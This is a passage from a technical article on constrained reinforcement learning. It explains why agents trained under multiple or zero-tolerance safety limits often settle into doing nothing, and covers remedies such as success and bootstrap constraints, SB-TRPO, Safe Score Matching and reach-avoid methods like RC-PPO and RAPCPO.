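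Indicators don't capture degree. A character slightly above the speed limit incurs the same cost as one at top speed, so slowing down doesn't reduce the cost until the speed is back under the limit. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concedes that some aspects of behaviour may be inconvenient to express as indicators, but reports that indicators could express very diverse requirements in practice.

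### Multipliers with a fixed total

Each constraint has its own multiplier, and a multiplier that grows for too long can destabilise training, as with Minitaur's speed constraint. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained the agent for 7.5 million steps with an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and then for 2.5 million with a feasible one. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed.

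Bohez and colleagues had dealt with a single growing multiplier by dividing the objective by $1+\lambda$. Roy and colleagues extended the idea to $K$ constraints with a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k.$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, while $a_0$ gives the main reward a share $\lambda_0$. With $a_0 = 0$ and five constraints at $z_k = 0$, the reward and each constraint have a weight of 1/6. If the character keeps entering lava and the lava constraint's $z_k$ rises to 5, that constraint's weight rises to 0.97 and the reward's drops to 0.007. An unmet constraint can still dominate the objective, but it can't make the policy updates arbitrarily large. In the test with the impossible constraint, the normalised multipliers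 and the critic's errors stayed bounded.

The main reward gets only the weight that the constraints leave over, which Roy and colleagues identify as an obstacle to learning the task. The formula may also make it harder for a policy to stop doing nothing. An ordinary multiplier can fall to zero when the policy is well within the limit, but in the published method $z_k$ cannot go below zero, so a satisfied constraint keeps some of its weight. With $a_0 = 0$, a cost never weighs less than the reward. A character well within all its limits would then lose as much for one step in lava as it gains for reaching the goal, apart from discounting.

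### Five limits and an immobile character

The researchers trained the character with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Without constraints, the character quickly learned to rush to the goal, violating all five limits on the way. With any one limit imposed, it learned to do the task and respect that limit within 3 million steps.

Roy and colleagues trained the agent with all five limits together for 10 million steps and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The agent learned a feasible policy but failed the main task entirely. They report that it settled on "a trivial behavior" and in most episodes "simply stays immobile".

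This trivial feasible policy still required some learning. The character's energy falls at every step, so if it took no action, it would eventually run out and violate the energy limit. To stay feasible, the immobile character had to use the recharge action, which holds it in place. It also had to keep the marker in view to satisfy another limit.

The same character later reached the goal within all five limits, so better feasible policies existed. Training had failed to find them, which is one of the four causes of inactivity in the worked example.

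The agent has to break constraints before it can leave the immobile policy. A character that has just begun to walk can't yet avoid lava, manage its energy and watch the marker at once. The multipliers update every 2,000 steps based on those steps, so the lava constraint gains weight if the character spends more than 20 of them in lava. The same limit applies to speeding and low energy. Early attempts therefore tend to raise the penalties on moving before the agent has learned to move well.

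The limits also interfere with one another. The character can cross lava by jumping, but the limit on time off the ground discourages jumps, so the agent takes longer to discover that they help. Roy and colleagues also blame forgetting, because the agent can lose its ability to satisfy one constraint while it learns to satisfy another. It then cycles between constraints and never satisfies them all for long enough to make progress towards the goal.

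According to Roy and colleagues, several constraints can even split the feasible policies into completely disconnected regions. This can happen among the policies a network can represent, but not among all policies. Suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether the character stays put or follows an expert route to the goal. Both policies meet every limit, so any mixture of them does too. Raising the probability of the expert route from 0 to 1 would lead from the immobile policy to the successful one without breaking a limit. Training can't follow this path, because it requires the expert policy from the start and the character's network can't remember a coin toss.

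More constraints can also make training harder for a walking robot. In *ECO* (2026), a humanoid's episodes became significantly shorter when researchers raised the number of constraints from two to five.

Even a single constraint can lead an agent to do nothing if the agent overestimates costs. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents had to cross a maze by either a short, risky path or a long path whose fixed cost satisfied the limit. A risk-averse agent took neither path. The paper attributes this to cautious exploration, which led the agent to overestimate the long path's cost. An agent that explored more optimistically learned to take the long path. Unlike the character in the Arena, the maze agent had a safe way forward and needed only a better estimate of its cost.

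### Success as a constraint

The remedy in the Arena was a success constraint, which required the character to reach the goal in at least 99% of episodes. Staying still violates this constraint, so the constraint's multiplier rises for as long as the character doesn't move. Because the weights add up to 1, the other constraints lose weight. The agent can then enter lava or run out of energy while it learns to reach the goal, and correct these faults afterwards.

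With this constraint, the agent eventually satisfied all five limits and succeeded at the task, but it learned slowly because the success signal is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The Arena's discount factor of 0.9 weakens the signal further, since a success 50 steps away counts for only 0.005. The main reward is much more informative because it changes whenever the character gets closer to the goal, but its weight was still only the small share left over from the constraints.

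Roy and colleagues therefore linked the two in what they call a *bootstrap constraint*. The main reward receives the success constraint's weight whenever that is larger than its own:

$$\tilde\lambda_0 = \max(\lambda_0,\; \lambda_{\text{success}}).$$

Suppose that $a_0$ and the $z_k$ of the five limits are all 0, and the success constraint's number has risen to 3. The success constraint has a weight of 0.77, while each limit and the main reward have 0.04. The bootstrap constraint raises the main reward's weight to 0.77 as well, so each step towards the goal counts about twenty times as much as it would with a weight of 0.04. When the character succeeds often enough, the success multiplier falls and the main reward loses this extra weight.

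| Training in the Arena | Reaches the goal? | Meets the five limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | yes, learned very quickly | no |
| Five limits | no | yes |
| Five limits and success constraint | yes | yes |
| Five limits and bootstrap constraint | yes, learned much faster than with the success constraint alone | yes |

The method also worked with TD3 in place of SAC, so it doesn't depend on one training algorithm. It needed only one 10-million-step run for five limits, whereas the search over fixed penalties had failed on three of them after a billion steps.

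### A larger map

The researchers then moved to OpenWorld, a map about 30,000 times larger than the character, with multi-storey buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the character into the air. They removed the speed limit, kept the limits on the marker, jumping and energy unchanged, and tightened the limit on lava from 1% of steps to 0.1%. They also lowered the required success rate from 99% to 80%. After up to 50 million steps with the bootstrap constraint, the character completed the task and stayed within all four limits. The researchers report no run without the bootstrap constraint on this map, so the result shows that the method scales, but not that the character would have stood still without that constraint.

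Three of the limits were easy to reuse because they are frequencies, which mean the same on any map. Ramirez and colleagues likewise expect constraint levels to transfer between problems more naturally than penalty coefficients. A designer who changes maps may still have to tune the learning algorithm's settings. Roy and colleagues write on Ubisoft's website that they did not modify the settings for the multipliers, but the paper gives a learning rate of 0.03 with updates every 2,000 steps for the Arena, and 0.00005 with updates at every step for OpenWorld.

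### A task made only of constraints

Researchers at Sony used the zero-reward method of *Constraints as Rewards* to train a robot to stand up. One constraint concerns the robot's final pose. A robot that never moves doesn't reach that pose, so the multiplier on this constraint rises for as long as the robot stays down. If the constraints covered only how the robot moves, lying still could satisfy them all, and nothing in the objective would favour standing up.

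The researchers found the task hard to learn with hand-designed reward functions, but the constraints produced the desired motion in simulation and on the real robot.

Without a reward, all feasible policies are equally good. This suits a task with a clear end state, such as standing up, but not a task such as running as fast as possible. The character in the Arena still has a main reward, so once it satisfies all the constraints, it can earn more reward by reaching the goal sooner.

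### Defining success and choosing its rate

A success constraint excludes only the failures its definition covers. Brodeur's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* describes a Ubisoft project in which vehicles had to follow a path at a target speed. The first constraints covered speed and sideways distance from the path. The vehicles satisfied them by turning round at the start and driving away from the goal at the target speed until the episode ended. Standing still would have violated the speed constraints, so this trivial feasible policy kept the vehicles moving. A minimum speed had been enough for Minitaur, whose reward counted only forward motion. The vehicles also needed a constraint on progress along the path, and with it they learned the task in about 20 hours.

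The same project shows how easily a designer can set a limit that no policy can satisfy. A vehicle is never at exactly its target speed, so a constraint that counted every deviation as a violation would have a cost of 1 at every step. Brodeur warns that the weight on such a constraint would grow without bound and training would get stuck. He instead set separate limits on how often the vehicle drove above the target and how often it drove below it. Since the vehicle is always doing one or the other, the two limits must add up to at least 100%.

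Like Minitaur's minimum speed, the required success rate has to be attainable. If too many starting positions in the Arena had no route to the goal, the success constraint would receive almost all the weight, and the character could violate its limits on lava and speed with little penalty. Normalisation would keep training stable but would not prevent this.

Training also takes longer because the multipliers have to adapt while the policy learns. Roy acknowledges this but considers it worthwhile because it saves the designer several rounds of changing the reward and retraining. He recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task.

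The designer still has to choose the success rate that the constraint requires. Roy and colleagues explain that a high rate gives priority to the task, while a low one mainly gets the agent away from its starting point, after which the other constraints take priority. A low rate also permits more inaction. If the required rate were 50%, a character could reach the goal in half its episodes and stand still in the rest, and only the main reward would encourage it to do better.

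## Zero tolerance for harm: navigation in Safety Gymnasium

The character in the Arena could spend up to 1% of its steps in lava. A similar allowance makes no sense for a robot that might run into people, so some researchers set the limit on expected cost to zero. Under this limit, several standard algorithms train robots that avoid the task, and many of these robots still break the limit. Most of the evidence comes from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for comparing constrained algorithms.

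### Robots, hazards and the usual limit

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends OpenAI's Safety Gym with more robots and tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. In the navigation tasks, a robot with simulated lidar has to avoid hazards, which are patches of ground where it incurs a cost. The simplest robot, Point, can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Car steers with two separately driven wheels. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a target, which then moves to a new place. In Push, it moves a box to the target, and in Circle, it drives laps without crossing a boundary. Another group of tasks imposes a speed limit on MuJoCo robots such as Hopper and Swimmer.

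The documentation page Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* lists ten hazards and ten fragile vases for the hardest version, level 2. A run lasts 1,000 steps, and the reward at each step is

$$r_t = b\,(D_{t-1} - D_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the target and $b$ is a fixed factor. Reaching the target earns a bonus. The sample code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* computes the reward in the same way, with no survival bonus and no penalty for waiting. A robot that stands still therefore earns exactly zero, and a robot that moves away from the target loses reward.

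The usual limit is a total cost of 25 per run. If each step in a hazard costs 1, the robot can spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. The main problem for simple robots is exceeding this limit. In the easier level 1 of Goal, CPO earned 78% of an unconstrained agent's reward with both Point and Car, but exceeded the limit by 10% with Point and 63% with Car.

With Doggo, a four-legged robot that is harder to control, some policies collapse even at a cost limit of 25. In its level-1 Goal task, three of the algorithms that Ji and colleagues tested had zero cost and earned at most 5% of the unconstrained reward. CPO earned 30% with only half the permitted cost, so better feasible policies existed.

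### A limit of zero

Because costs in these tasks are never negative, a limit of zero is a hard constraint. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, December 2025) argues that this is the right requirement whenever a violation would be a catastrophe, and that a positive limit in such cases is a tuning setting presented as a safety requirement. The amount of violation agents needed to make progress ranged from about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 in the speed and circle tasks.

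A Lagrange multiplier falls only while the cost is under the limit, so it can never fall when the limit is zero. Suppose the step size is 0.01 and an untrained robot has an average cost of 20 for its first 100 updates. The multiplier rises from 0 to 20. If the robot then avoids every hazard, the multiplier stays at 20 for the rest of training. Under a limit of 25, the same multiplier would fall to zero after 80 updates at zero cost. An idle robot with a torque limit can start moving again because its multiplier falls, but an idle robot with a zero limit can't recover this way.

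Slater's condition also fails, because no policy has a cost below zero. But a policy with no violations incurs no penalty however high the multiplier is. In a finite problem, the best policy for every multiplier above $\lambda^*$ is therefore the one with the most reward among those that cause no harm, so a high multiplier doesn't make idleness the best policy. The three-action robot was different because running always used torque. The difficulty here is in learning, because a robot that has just begun to steer towards the target incurs the full penalty for each clumsy approach.

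Some agents overcome this difficulty. In *Safe Score Matching*, Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) used two Lagrangian methods to train agents with a limit of zero on Car's level-1 Goal task, with the objects in the same places in every run. One agent reached about 15 targets per run at an average cost of 5.7, and the other reached 19 at a cost of 1.3. Both exceeded the limit, but neither collapsed into doing nothing. The fixed layout probably made the task much easier than if the hazards moved.

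### Constrained Policy Optimization and its recovery step

CPO doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limits, not only the final one. For each update, CPO collects data with the current policy $\pi_k$ and looks for a better policy inside a *trust region*, where the action probabilities differ only slightly from the current ones. CPO measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the states the current policy visits. If a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the probabilities shift to about 57% and 43%.

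With one constraint, the update is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_R(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The states in these averages come from the current policy $\pi_k$ and the actions from the new policy $\pi$. The advantage $A_R(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$, and $A_C$ is the same for cost. CPO can therefore estimate the effect of a new policy without running it. The estimate is accurate only for small policy changes, which is why the trust region is necessary.

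Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

$\theta$ is the weights of the policy network, $b$ is the gradient of the cost, and $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows as the weights change. The step goes to the edge of the trust region in the direction that reduces cost fastest, and its formula doesn't include the reward gradient.

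In the original tests, which rewarded simulated robots for running in a circle or collecting apples, CPO kept costs close to their limits. A four-legged robot trained with a fixed penalty of 1 incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. An adaptive multiplier that started at 1,000 kept simple robots within the limit, but they lost much of their return.

CPO's guarantee is weak at a limit of zero. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an ordinary update the cost is at most

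$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the excess can be as large as $1400\,\epsilon$. Setting $d = 0$ does nothing to shrink it.

### How recovery steps can block a safe route

Under a positive limit, recovery steps end once the cost is low enough. *SB-TRPO* proves with a two-state example that they may never end under a zero limit. The two states can be pictured as a doorway and a room. In the doorway, the agent either enters, which earns a reward of 1 one step later, or stays out and earns nothing. In the room, it acts either carefully, at no cost, or carelessly, which can cause harm. If the agent enters with probability $p$ and acts carelessly once inside with probability $q$, the return is $\gamma p$ and the expected cost is proportional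 to $pq$. The best policy always enters and is always careful, with a return of $\gamma$ and no cost.

If the agent starts with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, it has some cost, so CPO takes recovery steps.

1. **A recovery step never raises $p$.** If it did, the agent could adopt the same new $q$ and leave $p$ alone. That policy would have a lower cost and be closer to the old one, so the step with the higher $p$ can't have been the best reduction.
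2. **Neither probability ever reaches zero**, because giving up an action completely would make the KL divergence infinite.
3. **The cost therefore never reaches zero**, so CPO never gets to an update that considers reward, and the return never exceeds $\gamma p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting value of $p$.

The agent may even lose reward. For a very small trust region and a discount factor close to 1, recovery steps change the two probabilities in the ratio

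$$\frac{dp}{dq} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-q},$$

which keeps $\frac{p}{1-p}(1-q)$ constant. If both probabilities start at one half, this constant is one half. As $q$ approaches zero, $p$ approaches one third. The agent has become careful, so it could enter every time without risk, but it enters less often than it did before training.

The proof assumes that the agent knows its exact expected cost. In practice, it estimates the cost from a batch of runs, and once careless behavior is rare enough, a batch contains no violations. The measured cost is then zero, and CPO can learn to enter more often. Recovery steps are therefore a lasting problem only where violations keep appearing in the data.

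### Asking for part of the possible reduction

SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, has no separate recovery step. Each update must lower the cost by at least a fraction $\beta$ of the largest reduction available in the trust region, and otherwise it maximises reward:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr), \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta.$$

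Here $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region. If the current cost is 20 and the lowest reachable cost is 16, then $\beta = 0.75$ requires a cost of 17 or less. With $\beta = 1$ the update is essentially CPO with a limit of zero.

In the doorway, a small recovery step from $p = q = 0.5$ lowers the probability of entering by half a percentage point for every point it lowers carelessness. With $\beta = 0.75$, the agent instead achieves its reduction almost entirely by being less careless, and it enters slightly more often than before.

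The researchers prove that for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the return converges to the best return among policies with that cost. If harmless policies exist, the agent ends up with the most rewarding of them. Unlike RCPO's convergence theorem, this one rules out a policy that needlessly does nothing. It holds only for finite problems with exact costs and returns and an unlimited number of exact updates.

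A neural network needs an approximation. The algorithm computes the step $\Delta_R$ that most improves reward and the step $\Delta_C$ that most reduces cost, then blends them:

$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_R + \mu\,\Delta_C.$$

The method gives the cost step the smallest weight $\mu$ that achieves the required reduction in cost. If the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 4, then $\beta = 0.75$ requires three quarters of that reduction, or 3, and $\mu$ is 0.8. A small enough combined step lowers the cost whenever the cost gradient isn't zero. It also doesn't lower the reward if the cost step alone wouldn't.

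The approximation loses some of the benefit. In the doorway, it at first makes the agent enter less often, down to about 41%. The agent starts entering more often again only when carelessness has fallen to about 10%, a reversal that does not happen with CPO.

### Ten other algorithms at a limit of zero

The researchers compared SB-TRPO with ten existing algorithms, including CPO, RCPO and two other Lagrangian methods, on seven tasks. They set every limit to zero and trained each agent for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table gives average reward and the share of runs without any violation.

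| Task | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.96, 99% | 7.5, 99% |
| Point Push | −1.6, 77% | 0.43, 79% |
| Car Push | −1.4, 93% | 0.53, 71% |
| Point Goal | −1.5, 86% | 2.4, 68% |
| Car Goal | −0.89, 82% | 2.1, 66% |
| Hopper Velocity | 880, 100% | 860, 100% |
| Swimmer Velocity | −3.8, 99% | 49, 98% |

CPO's collapse is clearest in Car Circle, where both algorithms were safe in 99% of runs but SB-TRPO earned almost eight times as much reward. The update directions support the explanation based on recovery steps. In this task, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, so they did little or nothing to increase reward. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to the gradient, close enough to increase reward.

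CPO did not collapse in Hopper Velocity. Its measured cost there was zero, so it met the limit and could optimize for reward. A speed limit is also easier to satisfy than a field of hazards, because a robot can slow down without giving up its task. Still, the score of 880 is weak evidence of how far the robot hopped. If Hopper's usual survival bonus of 1 per step applies, balancing on the spot for a full run would score about 1,000.

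C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that also has a recovery phase, earned only 4.2 in the same task, with no violations in any run. Its robot probably fell over almost immediately, which ended the run before it could break the speed limit.

The Lagrangian methods were less consistent. In Point Goal, RCPO earned almost exactly zero reward, as would be expected if its multiplier had grown too large. PPO-Lagrangian earned 2.8, more than SB-TRPO, but violated the limit in more than half its runs. The researchers note that under a zero limit, such methods depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

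### Standing still or driving away

A robot that stands still in the Goal task can't earn a negative reward. As long as the target stays in place, the step rewards add up to $b$ times the difference between the robot's starting and final distances from the target. If $b$ is 1 and the robot never reaches a target, CPO's average of −1.5 means that Point finished, on average, 1.5 units farther from the target than it started, in a task whose objects lie within a square four units wide.

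Videos of the trained policies are consistent with this. In Car Goal, the robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO avoided the area that contained the targets and hazards. In Swimmer Velocity, they sometimes swam backwards and sometimes stayed still. In Car Circle, they drove back and forth near the centre, which earned a little reward and kept them away from the boundaries.

Exploration noise is a likely reason for the retreat. Even a robot that tries to park keeps making small random movements and may drift into a hazard. Staying far from hazards reduces this risk, and a recovery step does not account for the reward lost by retreating.

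In Point Goal, CPO's robot had a reward of −1.5 and an average cost of 9.3. It made no useful progress, and its policy wasn't feasible because 14% of its runs contained a violation. A robot that never moved would have done better, earning zero reward and incurring no cost unless it started in contact with a hazard or a vase.

### Whether SB-TRPO pays for reward with safety

In Car Circle, Point Push and Swimmer Velocity, SB-TRPO earned much more reward than CPO with about the same share of safe runs. In Car Push and the two Goal tasks, its share of safe runs was 16 to 22 percentage points lower than CPO's. About a third of its runs in the Goal tasks contained a violation, though the constraint allows none.

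SB-TRPO's lower safety explains only part of its extra reward. Suppose a designer ran the SB-TRPO policy in 44% of Point Goal runs and left the robot parked in the others. If a parked robot is safe, 86% of all runs would be safe, the same as with CPO, but the average reward would be about 1.05 instead of CPO's −1.5. The same calculation gives 1.1 instead of −0.89 for Car Goal, and 0.13 instead of −1.4 for Car Push. CPO's policies in these tasks are therefore poor even for someone who cares mostly about safety.

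A designer can also adjust the balance between safety and reward through $\beta$. Between 0.6 and 0.9, higher values gave more safe runs and less reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear. The main comparison used 0.75 for every task. The researchers chose this value after a small search but left the other algorithms at their library's default settings, apart from the limit, so the comparison somewhat favours SB-TRPO.

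Part of SB-TRPO's advantage disappears when the other algorithms get a looser limit. The researchers repeated four of the tasks with a limit of 15 and counted the reward from any run with a violation as zero. By this measure, C-TRPO's score in Point Goal rose from −2.2 to 1.2, with 66% of runs safe, and RCPO's rose from about zero to 1.0, with 71% safe. SB-TRPO scored 1.6, with 68% safe. Much of the collapse in this task therefore came from using these algorithms with a limit of exactly zero.

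In Car Circle, the higher score under the looser limit wasn't worth the loss of safety. C-TRPO's score rose from 0.54 to 11, above SB-TRPO's 7.5, but its share of safe runs fell from 97% to 69%. A single positive limit can't suit both tasks, so a designer would have to find one for each by trial and error.

No algorithm came close to perfect safety in the harder navigation tasks. The researchers attribute this partly to sparse costs. A robot that narrowly misses a hazard gets the same zero cost as one that stays well clear, so it learns little from near misses. They recommend additional safeguards for any robot in real use.

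### Deciding on recovery state by state

CPO decides whether the whole policy needs a recovery step, so if the robot hits hazards in one part of the map, that step ignores reward everywhere. Safe Score Matching (SSM), which Li and colleagues published in September 2026, makes this decision separately in each state and uses no multiplier.

The constraint is a function $h(s)$ that must not be positive in any state the robot visits. For a speed limit, $h$ could be the current speed minus the permitted speed. A safety critic learns the worst violation that will occur after an action if the robot behaves as safely as possible from then on:

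$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\bigl\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\bigr\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If some action in the current state has a value of zero or less, the robot can still stay safe, and training favours the most rewarding of these safe actions. If no such action exists, training favours the actions with the smallest worst violation.

This removes the obstacle in the doorway example. CPO discourages entering because the agent's current behaviour in the room is sometimes careless. An accurate safety critic rates entering as safe because a careful action is available inside, so the agent can learn to enter and to be careful at the same time.

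SSM also chooses actions with a diffusion model instead of the usual normal distribution. A diffusion model turns random noise into an action over several steps. It can represent a choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, which a normal distribution has trouble representing. In the comparison of two Lagrangian methods at a zero limit, the agent with a diffusion policy reached 19 targets and the one with a normal distribution reached 15, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on the safety critic.

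Li and colleagues tested SSM on two of Safety Gymnasium's speed tasks. The table gives average reward, then cost, over five seeds.

| Method | Constraint | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | every state | 2754, 0.0 | 45, 0.5 |
| RESPO | every state | 2323, 8.4 | 37, 8.4 |
| RAC | every state | 5014, 391.7 | 75, 14.5 |
| ALGD | average cost at most 25 | 2695, 42.0 | 49, 6.5 |
| CAL | average cost at most 25 | 2631, 28.3 | 31, 27.9 |

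A motionless HalfCheetah would also have a cost of zero, but SSM's robot ran. Its reward per step is at most its forward speed, so a total reward of 2754 over 1,000 steps implies an average speed of at least 2.75, or 86% of the permitted 3.21. RAC's average includes two failed seeds in which its multiplier fell to about zero and the robot then broke the speed limit at almost every step.

CPO had the least trouble with Hopper in the speed tasks, so they are a mild test for collapse. On Car's level-1 Goal task with the fixed layout, SSM reached almost 19 targets per run, and 93.5% of its runs contained no violation. Li and colleagues did not test SSM on the level-2 tasks in which CPO's robots drove away.

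SSM depends on the accuracy of its safety critic, which has to learn from the robot's changing experience. If the critic wrongly classified most states as beyond rescue, the robot would train mostly on recovery, much as CPO's robots did. If it overestimated safety, the robot would pursue reward through unsafe actions. Li and colleagues show how a known bound on the critic's error would translate into a safety margin, but they have no such bound, and their analysis assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

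## Reaching a goal with a required probability at the lowest cost

In Safety Gymnasium, reaching a target earns reward, so a robot that never reaches one can still satisfy every limit. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, make success itself the requirement. In their example, a driverless vehicle has to cross a warehouse to a loading dock without hitting a worker, using as little battery power as possible. People move unpredictably, so the designer asks for success with a probability of at least $p$:

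$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr{}_\pi(\text{reach the target before any unsafe state}) \ge p,$$

where $T$ is the step at which the run ends. This is the stochastic minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. As with Minitaur's minimum speed, the task is the constraint and the cost is the objective. A parked vehicle uses no power, but it never reaches the dock, so it is infeasible for any $p$ above zero. The requirement applies separately to every state from which some policy can achieve $p$. From all other states, the policy should simply maximise its chance of success.

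### Why a weighted reward blurs the requirement

A designer could instead reward success and subtract a weighted cost, but the total score then does not show how often the agent succeeds. If success earns 20 and the weight is 1, a policy that always succeeds at a cost of 8 scores 12 on average, and so does one that succeeds in 60% of runs at no cost.

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) constructs a problem in which no weight gives the right policy. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability.

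| Start | Choice | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cheap goal | 10 | 10 |
| A | expensive goal | 20 | 20 |
| B | only goal | 30 | 20 |
| B | give up | 0 | 0 |

The lowest-cost policy that always reaches a goal has an average cost of 20. No weight on cost produces this policy, because the agent chooses the low-cost goal from A only if the weight is above 1 and avoids giving up in B only if the weight is below 2/3. Limiting the average cost to 20 doesn't produce it either. The policy with the most reward under that limit goes to the high-cost goal from A and gives up in a third of its runs from B, so it fails in a sixth of all runs with the same average cost.

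The example depends on the goals having different rewards. If every goal earned 20, any positive weight below 2/3 would work, but the designer would have to know that the most expensive necessary route costs 30.

Both papers state that a CMDP cannot express the minimum-cost reach-avoid problem. An undiscounted CMDP can express a similar problem, because the probability of success is the expected value of an indicator and can be constrained, as in the video-game character example. That constraint applies to the average over starting states rather than to each one. Neither paper tests this formulation. The constrained methods they use for comparison keep the goal in the reward and limit the cost, so doing nothing satisfies the limit.

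### RC-PPO and deterministic systems

So and colleagues' algorithm, RC-PPO, assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It adds two items to the state: a flag that records whether the agent has ever been in an unsafe state, and a budget $z$ that shrinks by the cost of each step. The agent succeeds if it reaches the target with a clean flag and a budget of at least zero. The lowest possible cost is therefore the smallest starting budget with which the agent can still succeed. RC-PPO looks for it in two phases:

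1. It gives each training run a random starting budget, and trains one policy and one value function for all budgets.
2. It makes the policy deterministic, refines the value function, and searches for the smallest budget that the value function rates as sufficient.

In one test, a pendulum had to swing up to the vertical. The policy saved energy but never reached the vertical when the budget was small, and reached it quickly but wasted energy when the budget was large. If the value function is accurate, the search in the second phase rejects budgets that are too small for success, and so rejects the inactive policies that go with them.

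RC-PPO reduced costs by up to 57% compared with existing methods, at similar success rates. On the pendulum, an ordinary agent with a cost weight of 10 succeeded in only 31% of runs. With a weight of 0.1 it always succeeded, but its cost was 98, compared with 35 for RC-PPO. A grid search over reward sizes and cost weights found no setting that did as well as RC-PPO. When the researchers added large random errors to the pendulum's control, RC-PPO still always succeeded, but its cost rose to 133, close to the ordinary agent's 150.

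### A lower bound on the probability of success

Pan and colleagues' algorithm, RAPCPO, allows for random dynamics. It builds on a *certificate*, a function whose value in a state never exceeds the true probability of success from there under the current policy. They take their first certificate from *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024):

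$$v(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{in the target,} \\ 0 & \text{in an unsafe state,} \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

A run that succeeds after $T$ steps contributes $\gamma^T$ to $v$, and a run that fails contributes nothing. Since $\gamma^T$ is at most 1, $v$ cannot exceed the probability of success. If $v$ is at least $p$ in the starting state, the policy meets the requirement there.

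This certificate is hard to learn from. Until the agent first reaches the target, its experience gives no evidence that any action improves its chances of getting there. The agent does get feedback on cost at every step, and it can usually reduce that cost by moving less. Pan and colleagues warn that such an agent may stay near its starting region instead of exploring.

### A denser signal

RAPCPO therefore learns a different value. The function $g$ is $-M$ in the target and positive elsewhere, usually larger at greater distances. The function $h$ is $M$ in unsafe states and $-M$ elsewhere. Then

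$$V(s) = \max\bigl\{h(s),\; \min\{g(s),\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}\bigr\}.$$

Lower values are better. Pan and colleagues prove that wherever $V$ is negative, the probability of success is at least $-V/M$.

The risk of accidents lowers this bound below the actual probability of success. Suppose the next step leads to the target with probability 0.75 and to an unsafe state with probability 0.25. Without discounting, $V$ is $-0.75M + 0.25M = -0.5M$, so the bound is 50% although the agent succeeds 75% of the time.

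The distance in $g$ affects the exact solution less than one might expect from the formula. If a policy never reaches the target or an unsafe state, $V$ is zero everywhere, however far the target is. Distance can guide the agent only before its estimates converge, or where the risk of an accident makes $V$ positive.

Even so, with equal training, the new value raised the success rate from 32% to 94% for a simulated Hopper and from 45% to 78% in a navigation task. The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from distance, because $V$ also penalises accidents, while the simpler certificate gives them the same value as never arriving.

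### Correcting for long routes

Discounting makes the bound too low when the route is long. Suppose a vehicle reaches its dock in 80% of runs, always after 500 steps, and never has an accident. With RAPCPO's discount factor of 0.999, the bound is $0.8 \times 0.999^{500} = 0.49$, so the vehicle appears to miss a required probability of 0.5.

RAPCPO corrects for this with the average discount over successful runs, $\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^T \mid \text{success}]$, and estimates the probability of success as

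$$\hat p(s) = -\frac{V(s)}{M\,\phi(s)}.$$

For the vehicle, $\phi$ is 0.61 and the estimate is 0.8, which is correct. A separate network learns $\phi$ from successful runs. Without the correction, RAPCPO's policies had higher costs. But Pan and colleagues point out that the corrected estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. If the network's output for $\phi$ were 0.5, the estimate for the vehicle would be 0.97.

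The policy update depends on how this estimate compares with $p$ in each state:

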